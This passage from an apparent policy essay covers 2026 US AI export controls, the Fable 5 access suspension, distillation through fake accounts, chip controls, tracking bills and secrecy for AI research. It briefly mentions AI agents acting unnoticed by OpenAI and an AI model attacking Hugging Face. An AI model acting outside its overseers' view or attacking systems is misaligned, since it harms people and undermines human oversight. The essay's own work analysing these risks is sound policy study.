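Commerce could also argue that access amounts to a slow release of the model, because a user who asks enough questions can copy part of it through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version.

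The order also went further than its stated grounds. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, then applied it to every foreigner. Loveless (2026) makes the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the kind of capability they exist to govern. That is a good argument for controlling weights, but it doesn't explain how a customer receives the technology by using the model remotely.

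On balance, the department's authority over ordinary use looks weak. Legion raised this objection in its lawsuit, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Congress could give the department clear authority and add the standards of evidence and right of appeal that the June letter lacked.

It could also require the department to treat similar models alike. Four House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

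### Nationality as a guide to danger

Nationality is a poor way to identify terrorists and criminals. Even if perfectly enforced, the June order would have allowed an American planning an attack to keep using Fable and barred a Canadian programmer at Legion from using it.

Barring foreign users would shut out many harmless people for each attacker it stopped, even if foreigners were much more likely to be dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign, and that 100 users are planning an attack, 90 of them foreign. Foreigners would then be six times as likely as Americans to be planning an attack. Barring all of them would stop those 90, but it would also shut out about 670,000 harmless people for each attacker stopped and leave the ten American attackers with full access.

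Many of the people shut out would be defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, Ukraine's digital ministry, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the users of the company's restricted cyber models. Polish staff used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely sold brand of router, and the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks already under way. Rozenshtein adds that a strict rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair a model's safeguards.

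Nationality is also hard to check. A passport check at sign-up would establish only the account holder's nationality, but many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such companies might have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that could pass a foreigner's request to a restricted model. An attacker could also use an American's account.

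A better argument for treating some foreign users more strictly is that American police can't easily arrest them, but that depends on where users are rather than on their nationality. The police can arrest a Canadian in California but may not be able to reach an American hiding abroad. Restricting by nationality makes more sense when the worry is a rival government, which can put pressure on its own citizens. Even then, restricting users from a few countries would give most of the protection of restricting all foreigners, and a competent intelligence service could recruit an American to open the account.

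Lutnick's second letter let approved organisations share Mythos with their foreign employees, so access from then on depended on whether somebody had vetted the employer. Anthropic's three tiers follow the same principle, but also take into account the work the customer wants to do. This approach excludes fewer harmless people and gives the company someone to hold responsible, though it favours those who work for established organisations.

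### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gets around controls that judge requests one at a time, because someone copying a model can train their own on its answers to thousands of harmless questions about mathematics or programming. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found about 24,000 fake accounts used to copy Claude in this way.

Someone copying a model can spread the questions across many accounts, so that each looks like an ordinary customer's. If 24,000 accounts each asked only 100 questions, the copier would still have 2.4 million answers. A limit on how much each customer may ask therefore doesn't help much unless the company can also tell which accounts belong together.

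Distilling a hosted model still requires chips and a reasonably capable model of one's own to train, so most terrorist cells could not do it. They would have to wait for a company to publish its copy.

Distillation trains a copy on the original model's answers, so the copy can learn only from what those answers contain. If Claude refuses to explain how to enhance a virus, the copier has no explanation to train on. But ordinary programming skills are also useful for hacking, and no company could block programming questions without ruining its product. Distillation is therefore more likely to spread dangerous hacking ability than dangerous knowledge of biology, at least while the biology safeguards work.

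It is hard to know how much of a particular model's ability comes from copying. Kratsios's claim about Fable and Kimi K3, for example, is hard to assess because the public had been able to use Fable for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 appeared, three in June and 15 after the shutdown. If he is right, the copying was either very quick or confined to the last stage of training. Either way, Moonshot would have needed a strong model to start with.

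Stricter identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could pay real people to open real ones. A rule against foreign users could also be evaded, since someone willing to create 24,000 fake accounts could register them under false American identities.

Monitoring across accounts is more promising, because large-scale copying may leave a pattern that no single account shows. But it requires companies to keep customers' data longer, and a copier could spread its questions over several companies so that none of them saw the whole pattern. The second problem is a good reason for Congress to grant the antitrust protection American companies have requested. Companies could also show customers less of a model's reasoning, which would give copiers less to imitate but make it harder for honest users to check an answer.

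The Remote Access Security Act might let the government penalise foreign laboratories or make companies block them, but officials would still have to find out who was behind each account. The surest remedy is to withhold a new model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This protects the model from most copiers, but it also denies access to others who might have used it well.

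## Controlling chips and rented computing power

Even training a copy of a hosted model on its answers requires chips. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. All four apply much more strongly to a state or a large company than to a small group.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that large collections of chips are easy to detect because the buildings and their power supply are hard to hide. A small group is harder to detect, since eight chips fit in one server.

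Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Anyone can copy a published paper, but two people can't use the same computing power at the same time. A state that wants 100,000 chips has to deal with sellers who know their largest customers, but excluding a group that wants only eight would require every reseller and cloud company in the world to turn it away.

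Computing power can also be measured. Officials can count an owner's chips, look up their speed and work out the most computation the owner could do in a month. With that figure they can rule out a large training run, but they can't determine what a small one is for.

The chip supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, which designs more than 90% of data-centre GPUs. Governments that control these companies can hold back a rival's chip industry for years. But a small group can manage with chips already in circulation by buying a used server or renting one.

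Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of these controls, partly to protect privacy, and they don't claim to have an answer for small groups. They also warn that a specialised model can be dangerous without much computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed far less computation than today's best-known general models.

### How many chips an attacker needs

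The number of chips a job needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds available).

A new American export rule lets us estimate a chip's speed. It sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). One H100 therefore counts for about 16,000 units. A chip's total is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, an H100 can therefore do at most about 10^15 operations per second. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so we assume that a run gets 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

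The size of a frontier training run also has to be assumed, because leading companies increasingly keep it secret. Suppose it takes 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order and 125 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Suppose adapting an existing model takes 10^22 operations. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to retrain a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion word fragments, and many adaptations would need much less.

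| Job | Operations | Chips | Time | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 5 × 10^26 | About 160,000 | 90 days | About 200 megawatts |
| Adapting an existing model | 10^22 | 8 | About 36 days | About 10 kilowatts |

If chips rent for $3 an hour each, the adaptation would cost about $21,000. Eight chips might not have enough memory for the largest open models, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a frontier model could take a few dozen chips. The group might then have to rent more chips or use a smaller model.

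The frontier run needs 20,000 times as many chips as the adaptation. Even if export controls limited smugglers to a thousandth of the chips needed for a frontier run, they would have 160. Those would be almost useless for training a frontier model, but enough for 20 groups to each run the adaptation on eight chips.

Chip controls can restrict who trains frontier models and limit how many copies an attacker runs at once. They can't stop a small group from adapting a model it has already downloaded, but they could still delay the group by slowing down the company whose open model it is waiting for.

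### Export licences and country tiers

The United States still relies mainly on export licences. The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case, but not Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

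Requiring licences only for chip exports to China does little if buyers in other countries can resell the chips there. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have dealt with this by requiring licences for exports to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could get almost nothing. Most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also covered some model weights.

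Even this rule had an exemption for small orders. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the exemption would have let a company export more than twice the new rule's 12 million units without a licence. That is over 1,500 H100s, enough to give nearly 200 groups eight chips each.

The government never enforced the diffusion rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule, including the country tiers and a programme for pre-approved data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government document that rescinded the rule also introduced a much shorter list of countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that the chips will be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the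 United States are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on American chips without owning them, by renting them in a third country and sending its instructions over the internet. The Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS, 2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

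The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows it will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them out this way. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

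The rule relies on customer checks to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power through a middleman. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong to companies in the restricted countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed if another customer uses the chips to train models for such companies. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

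The threshold allows quite a lot of training. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than 50 years to complete the frontier run, but they could match the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of several data centres. The rule counts those chips together only if the sites share work as a unified whole, which inspectors may find hard to prove.

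It is also uncertain whether the bureau has the authority to do this because, as with Fable 5, remote use may not count as an export. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The new rule avoids part of this problem by regulating what owners do with the hardware after export.

None of this would affect a terrorist group that rented eight chips through a company in Belgium. The rule would not cover the company because of where it is headquartered, and the company would use about a hundredth of the threshold. A government could require cloud companies to check everyone who rents eight chips, but most of those customers would be start-ups, universities and other ordinary users. The cloud company would learn from the checks who was paying, but not what they were doing. A cloud company can measure how much computing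 power a customer uses, and can sometimes tell training a model from running one. To learn the subject of the training, it would probably have to inspect the customer's data, which would threaten privacy and trade secrets.

Customer checks are much better suited to large projects than to small ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, so a few companies could report most of the largest jobs. But if the computation needed to achieve a given ability falls sixfold a year, a job that takes 750 chips today will take eight in about two and a half years.

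### Smuggling and location checks

Smugglers can get around export licences. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of NBC's reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These are allegations, and one case can't show how many chips smugglers move in total.

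If the prosecutors are right, the case is still very large. At a hypothetical $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, more than a third of what the frontier run needs. Smuggling on this scale would matter to the competition between the United States and China. A terrorist group would need only one server, and nobody would notice one missing server in the totals.

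Location checks like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose are meant to catch chips diverted after a legal sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of that bill, recalled Nvidia representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

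Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that smaller specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand tampering by smugglers. Three security companies have also endorsed mandatory tracking, but they develop the technology and would profit from a law that required it.

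A location check can only show that a chip is in the wrong place, so an attacker who uses a legally purchased chip in a permitted country would pass it.

### The three bills in the defence package

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills on chips as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, agreed on 3 December to include them in the final text. They are not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

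| Bill | What it would do | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | Chip sellers and foreign data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Chipmakers and exporters |
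| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and impose American controls if they don't | Toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron |

The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a way to give Congress more control over licences. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, writes that the version introduced in the House would have given Congress 30 days to block certain sales before the Commerce Department approved them. A House committee advanced it by 42 votes to 2 in January. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House later added the provisions on overseas data centres. If these provisions become law, they could give the remote-access rule some of the legal backing it lacks.

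Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, report that the Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. How well the Act works will depend on what the Commerce Department requires. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to act and let it choose "periodic" inspections instead of electronic tracking. She argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her objection is sound.

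The MATCH Act is meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the Senate version would give American officials 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt similar restrictions. If they failed, the Commerce Department would itself restrict foreign companies' equipment. The Dutch government calls this unacceptable because it wants to decide what ASML may export.

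Negotiators weakened the bill's rules on maintenance before Scott approved it. The Senate version would have made officials refuse most licences to service restricted machines at designated Chinese factories. Under the new version, ASML and other toolmakers would still need licences, but officials could grant them. The maintenance rules could matter more than the limits on new sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory-chip companies have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. It also says that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months.

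### Whether the controls have slowed China

Critics say the controls have mainly helped Chinese chipmakers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by someone who served in Congress in the 1990s, compares the controls to a 1998 law that treated American communications satellites as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and American companies lost business. The columnist thinks the same is happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while American companies lost market share there. ASML's finance chief says the MATCH Act would speed up China's work on competing machines.

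Supporters can read the same evidence differently. American companies would lose market share in China under any effective ban, so the loss doesn't show that the ban failed. Huawei's figures give the number of chips, but not their speed or the unmet demand from Chinese developers. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to rent American chips abroad, and smugglers apparently found it worth the risk to send them to China. Both would have little reason to do so if Huawei's chips were as good and as easy to get.

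Both readings may be partly right. The controls probably make computing power more expensive for Chinese developers now, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which could weaken later controls. If Huawei's chips were as fast as an H100, its shipments for those six months would be enough for three or four frontier training runs at once, though developers would need many of those chips to run models for customers.

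The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows that the controls haven't kept China far behind, but nobody knows how good it would have been with unlimited American chips, and distillation may have made up for some of the shortage. How much the controls slow China matters for terrorism as well as for the rivalry between the two countries, because attackers can download China's open models.

### Using a chip registry to cap development

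Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then find out who had last held a missing chip. A government could use the registry to catch smugglers and to see who owned enough chips to train a frontier model.

A registry is much better suited to enforcing a cap on training than to finding a terrorist with one server. At the speed assumed above, 160,000 chips would reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a little over four hours. It would take 750 chips about 39 days, and eight chips nearly ten years. Inspectors enforcing the cap could therefore concentrate on owners with hundreds of chips or more and ignore almost everyone else.

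The treaty requires approval for runs above a lower threshold of 10^22 operations. This threshold would be harder to enforce, because eight chips can reach it in 36 days. To catch every such run, inspectors would have to track a great many owners with only a few chips each, which would do most of the harm to privacy that Sastry and colleagues want to avoid.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could also enforce limits by requiring regular approval to keep working. A regulator could then withhold approval from a smuggler or from a company planning a prohibited training run. Sastry and colleagues add that a large run could require approval from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Whoever controlled such mechanisms would have great power over the economy, and a hacker who broke into them could shut down data centres.

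The bills in Congress would provide only part of this system. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, so a cap at home would require similar records for American data centres. Inspectors would also need to know how the chips were being used, because most computing power goes to running existing models, which a cap on training would allow. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips could keep secure logs of their work, so that a company could prove it had obeyed the limit without revealing its data or methods. Many of the techniques for this were still at an early stage when they wrote.

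## Keeping algorithms from spreading without stopping research

Better training methods weaken chip controls because they get more capability out of each chip. A government that could keep new methods secret would therefore slow the spread of dangerous capabilities considerably. If costs fall sixfold a year, the group with $1 million that wants a capability costing $100 million today would wait about 2.6 years. If it could rely only on better chips, which improve by about 1.3× a year, it would wait more than 17 years, unless someone published an equivalent model sooner.

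Secrecy also keeps researchers from using each other's methods, which they need. Suppose five laboratories each find one improvement a year that cuts the computation needed for training by a third. If they all publish, each laboratory can combine the five improvements, and the computation it needs falls about 7.6-fold in a year, compared with 1.5-fold if they all keep their improvements secret. Real laboratories would often find the same improvements separately, so the difference would be smaller, but secrecy could still slow research a great deal even without a ban on it.

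MIRI accepts this consequence, and its treaty restricts the research itself. Anyone who wants research to continue has to keep methods from dangerous outsiders but not from other researchers, which is hard because both groups can read the same papers. Governments and companies can try to do this in four main ways.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Research it halts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy and staff vetting | One company's staff | The work of anyone the company excludes | Employees leave and take what they know with them |
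| Voluntary publication norm | Researchers who agree to it | None directly | Somebody else finds and publishes the same result |
| Export control of technical knowledge | Holders of unpublished methods | Joint work with foreigners who lack a licence | The holder publishes the method |
| State classification | Everyone under the country's laws, including universities | Open work on the secret subject | Leaks, and rediscovery abroad |

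### Company secrecy and staff vetting

Leading laboratories already withhold a lot of information, often including how much computation they use for training. This secrecy doesn't restrict a company's own research, but it gives competitors fewer results to build on.

A method is hard to keep secret because employees can take their knowledge of it to another company. Suppose 200 employees understand a method and 10% of them move to competitors each year. About five will have moved within three months, and a competitor needs to hire only one of them to learn the method. Even if their old company forbids them to take documents, they will remember which approach worked.

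Competitors can also learn from the product. Publishing an open-weight model reveals its design, because people need the design to run the model, although the weights don't show how the developer chose the training data. Even a hosted model shows competitors that a goal is achievable, so they don't have to spend money finding out.

Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, which suggests that secrecy doesn't protect a lead for long. The short gap doesn't show that competitors rediscover each secret method that quickly, since they may have used different methods or distilled the leading models. Either way, secrecy didn't keep the abilities those methods produced scarce.

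Vetting is meant to stop employees from passing secrets to a foreign government or a criminal group. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* says US officials considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June 2026 executive order after the industry objected. In a memorandum the same month, the president instead told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their models, including by vetting staff. The article recommends a published vetting framework based on the risk each person's access creates.

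Vetting people is much better than judging them by nationality, but it can at best find those with suspicious ties or motives. It won't identify an honest engineer who will accept a better job offer next year.

### Voluntary publication norms

Physicists tried voluntary secrecy before governments imposed it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how Leo Szilard and other scientists withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. Szilard was perhaps the first, in February 1940. Probably the most important of these papers reported that carbon, for example graphite, would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

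The physicists' restraint may have mattered a great deal, but its effect depended on luck. The Germans looked for the answer themselves and would have found it with a more careful experiment.

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews, so it released the model in stages. But OpenAI had disclosed enough about the model for two master's students at Brown University to build their own version. They published it to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

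Their copy also shows how a norm fails when some people don't accept it. Researchers often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a field that can agree on a rule, but it is much less useful to an American laboratory whose Chinese competitor will publish regardless of what the Americans decide.

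A norm should also take into account that secrecy makes laboratories harder to oversee. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, and outsiders need this to hold the laboratories accountable. This matters more now than it did in 2020, because in 2026 OpenAI failed to notice what its own agents were doing.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

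Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to decide which results to withhold. A publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. An amateur may not understand the published result, while a government laboratory might have discovered it by itself. Publication therefore most helps attackers whose capability lies between these two, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

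Defenders benefit if they learn something new and somebody can turn it into an effective defence that is cheap to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to its users automatically. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't, because it doesn't help anyone build defences against nuclear weapons, such as better bunkers.

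For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because AI is often used to exploit ordinary social habits. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. No software patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. The case against publishing is weaker for hacking than for biology, because companies can patch software.

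Suppose, for example, that a laboratory finds a training method that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation. A terrorist cell would never have discovered this by itself, but it would gain little from reading about it. Training a frontier model would still take about 16,000 chips, down from 160,000. Adapting an existing model would cost about $2,100 instead of $21,000, and a group serious about mass murder could probably afford either.

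The method would be far more useful to a medium-sized AI company, which has the engineers to apply it but might not have invented it. If a capability that used to cost $100 million now cost $10 million, the company could train a model it could not afford before. If the company then published the weights, the terrorist cell could download the finished model.

Defenders would also benefit some, since cheaper training would let more of them build their own tools. But the large companies that do much of the defending are also the most likely to find the method themselves, and a more efficient way to train models doesn't show anyone a particular weakness to fix. From a security standpoint alone, then, the laboratory has a reason to keep the method to itself, at least while other companies are publishing the weights of dangerous models.

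However, Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the benefits of publication beyond security. For a general training method, those benefits are very large, because the same discovery would make AI cheaper for hospitals and universities. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would apply at a later step, after the medium-sized company had used the method for other things.

The laboratory could compromise by publishing the idea but not the code. That would keep people who can run a program but can't write one from using the idea. It would hardly slow the medium-sized company, whose engineers could write the code from a good description.

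### Export controls and published research

American export rules mostly don't restrict open science. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes, among other things, information that is already published, the results of fundamental research, and what universities teach in their ordinary courses. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* defines "published" information as anything generally accessible to the interested public in any form.

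The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024) applies the exemption for fundamental research even before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish. A university can lose the exemption by accepting restrictions, such as a contract that keeps foreigners off a project or lets a sponsor decide whether the results appear. The exemption covers only what the research produces. If a company lends a university a controlled technology for an experiment, the exemption doesn't let the university share that technology freely.

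A training method that a company means to keep secret gets neither exemption, but it needs a licence only if the government has imposed a specific control on it. The government could probably do so under a 2018 law that allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited this power in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown.

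Such a control would have the same odd effect as the 2025 rule on weights, since a company could need a licence to explain its method to one foreign engineer but not to publish it. It would therefore hinder research most at companies that employ many foreigners, and it would not stop any company from giving its method away.

The government could narrow the exemptions instead, as it has for other technologies. It still controls files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even when somebody posts them online. Encryption source code printed in a book is exempt, but the same code in electronic form can still fall under the rules. A similar exception for AI might leave papers exempt but restrict code that is ready to train a model. Like the compromise of publishing only the idea, this would hinder unskilled people much more than a capable company.

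### Secrecy from birth

The strongest precedent for state control of research comes from nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making or using atomic weapons, or producing the material for them, was secret from the moment it came into existence, without an official having to review or mark it. The law applied to private and academic researchers as well as government scientists. A 1954 revision added weapon design to the information covered and let scientists share more with industry, to encourage nuclear power.

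Only one court has directly considered whether secrecy from birth is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. A federal district court in Wisconsin ordered it not to, reasoning that free speech could not protect information with the potential to destroy life. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

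The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower. If officials decide that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the government can order the inventor to keep the invention secret and can withhold the patent. A 1917 law had already given the patent commissioner a similar power over certain private inventions. But these laws apply only to people who seek patents. An AI company can keep a training method as a trade secret, or publish it without applying for a patent.

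To apply secrecy from birth to AI, Congress would have to define the secret subject, which would be much harder than it was for nuclear weapons. FlashAttention, the faster way of doing a standard calculation, helps train both harmless and dangerous models. A law broad enough to cover it would put much ordinary engineering under state control. A narrower law, such as one covering only techniques for teaching models to design pathogens, would be easier to justify and would interrupt far less research, but it would not slow the general improvements that make all training cheaper.

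A government agency would also have trouble keeping such a list up to date. Mark and Scher write that the president's budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed major American regulation and another 90 to review the final version, and that the public usually gets 30 to 60 days in between to comment. Those steps can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. If the computation needed for training falls sixfold a year, it falls more than threefold in eight months. Mark and Scher think Congress should exempt the agency from these steps.

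Classified AI research would leak, too. In 2023, secret assessments of the war in Ukraine spread through chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service. Officials are often reluctant to prosecute leakers because a trial can expose more of the secret. A training method could be especially hard to protect, since its main idea may fit in a few sentences and anyone who reads them can try it on rented chips, whereas someone who reads about a bomb still needs uranium to build it.

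Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court ruled against it. To win such a case, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

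In September 2025 Mark and Scher thought the government would struggle to meet this standard because AI had not yet caused destruction on anything like that scale. The attack on Hugging Face has since given the government better evidence that AI systems can do harm. But the attack came from a model that was already running, and the damage was far from irreparable. The government would still have to show that publishing a particular method would lead directly to a disaster, even though someone would first have to use the method to train a dangerous model and then use that model in an attack.

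### Whether code and weights are speech

The best-known case on computer code is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The American government then classed strong encryption as a munition, so he needed the State Department's permission to publish it. Lawfare recounts that the department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional.

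Bernstein's case didn't settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it had. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in November 1996. A panel of appeal judges ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could finish, and the case ended on a technicality a few years later without a final ruling from the appeal court.

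Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would probably protect training algorithms, because people write, read and teach them. They doubt that it would protect model weights, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea to someone else. Courts have also allowed limits on software because of what it does. One upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors. But Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point for later work, partly because the subject lies outside the expertise of the MIRI team that supervised it.

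Other lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects language models. One Lawfare article argues that they have a strong claim to protection as "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a chatbot's answer is hard to see as a message from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT may pick Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The second argument seems stronger for weights, which are even further from anything a person meant to say, though it doesn't rule out every free-speech claim.

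If Mark and Scher are right, the law protects algorithms more strongly than weights. This would suit a government worried about terrorists, which has more reason to control a finished dangerous model than a general method. Controlling the model would also interrupt less research, but it could still be difficult. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

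In October 2026 Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The system would then have a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that they were.

American courts have generally required four protections when officials license speech, as Mark and Scher explain:

1. The law must give clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
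2. Officials must decide promptly.
3. An applicant must be able to challenge a refusal in court.
4. The government must justify a refusal, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that publication is safe.

The Trump administration's testing framework would do badly on the first of these if it ever became compulsory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) already describes it as a de facto licensing system. The government still had not published the framework in mid-October.

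The fourth protection would weaken an advantage of licensing over testing, which is that a model stays unpublished when results are unclear. If the government has to quickly justify every refusal, a developer may be able to publish a model that nobody has shown to be either safe or dangerous. Officials would need good evidence about a model's abilities before the developer applied for a license, so they would have to begin testing it during training.

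## How the two kinds of restriction help and hinder each other

A government can restrict development, spread, both or neither. The table compares the four choices, assuming that most people obey the rules.

| Regime | Who can still build more capable models | Who can use them | Main danger left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Anyone with enough money and skill | Anyone, usually within months | Misuse and loss of control |
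| Spread only | Developers with enough chips | Customers the developers approve | Loss of control, and abuse by the developers or their governments |
| Development only | Nobody, above the limit | Anyone can use existing open models and new ones below the limit | Misuse of those models |
| Both | Nobody, above the limit | Only approved users get dangerous models that nobody has yet published | Secret projects, and misuse of copies already downloaded |

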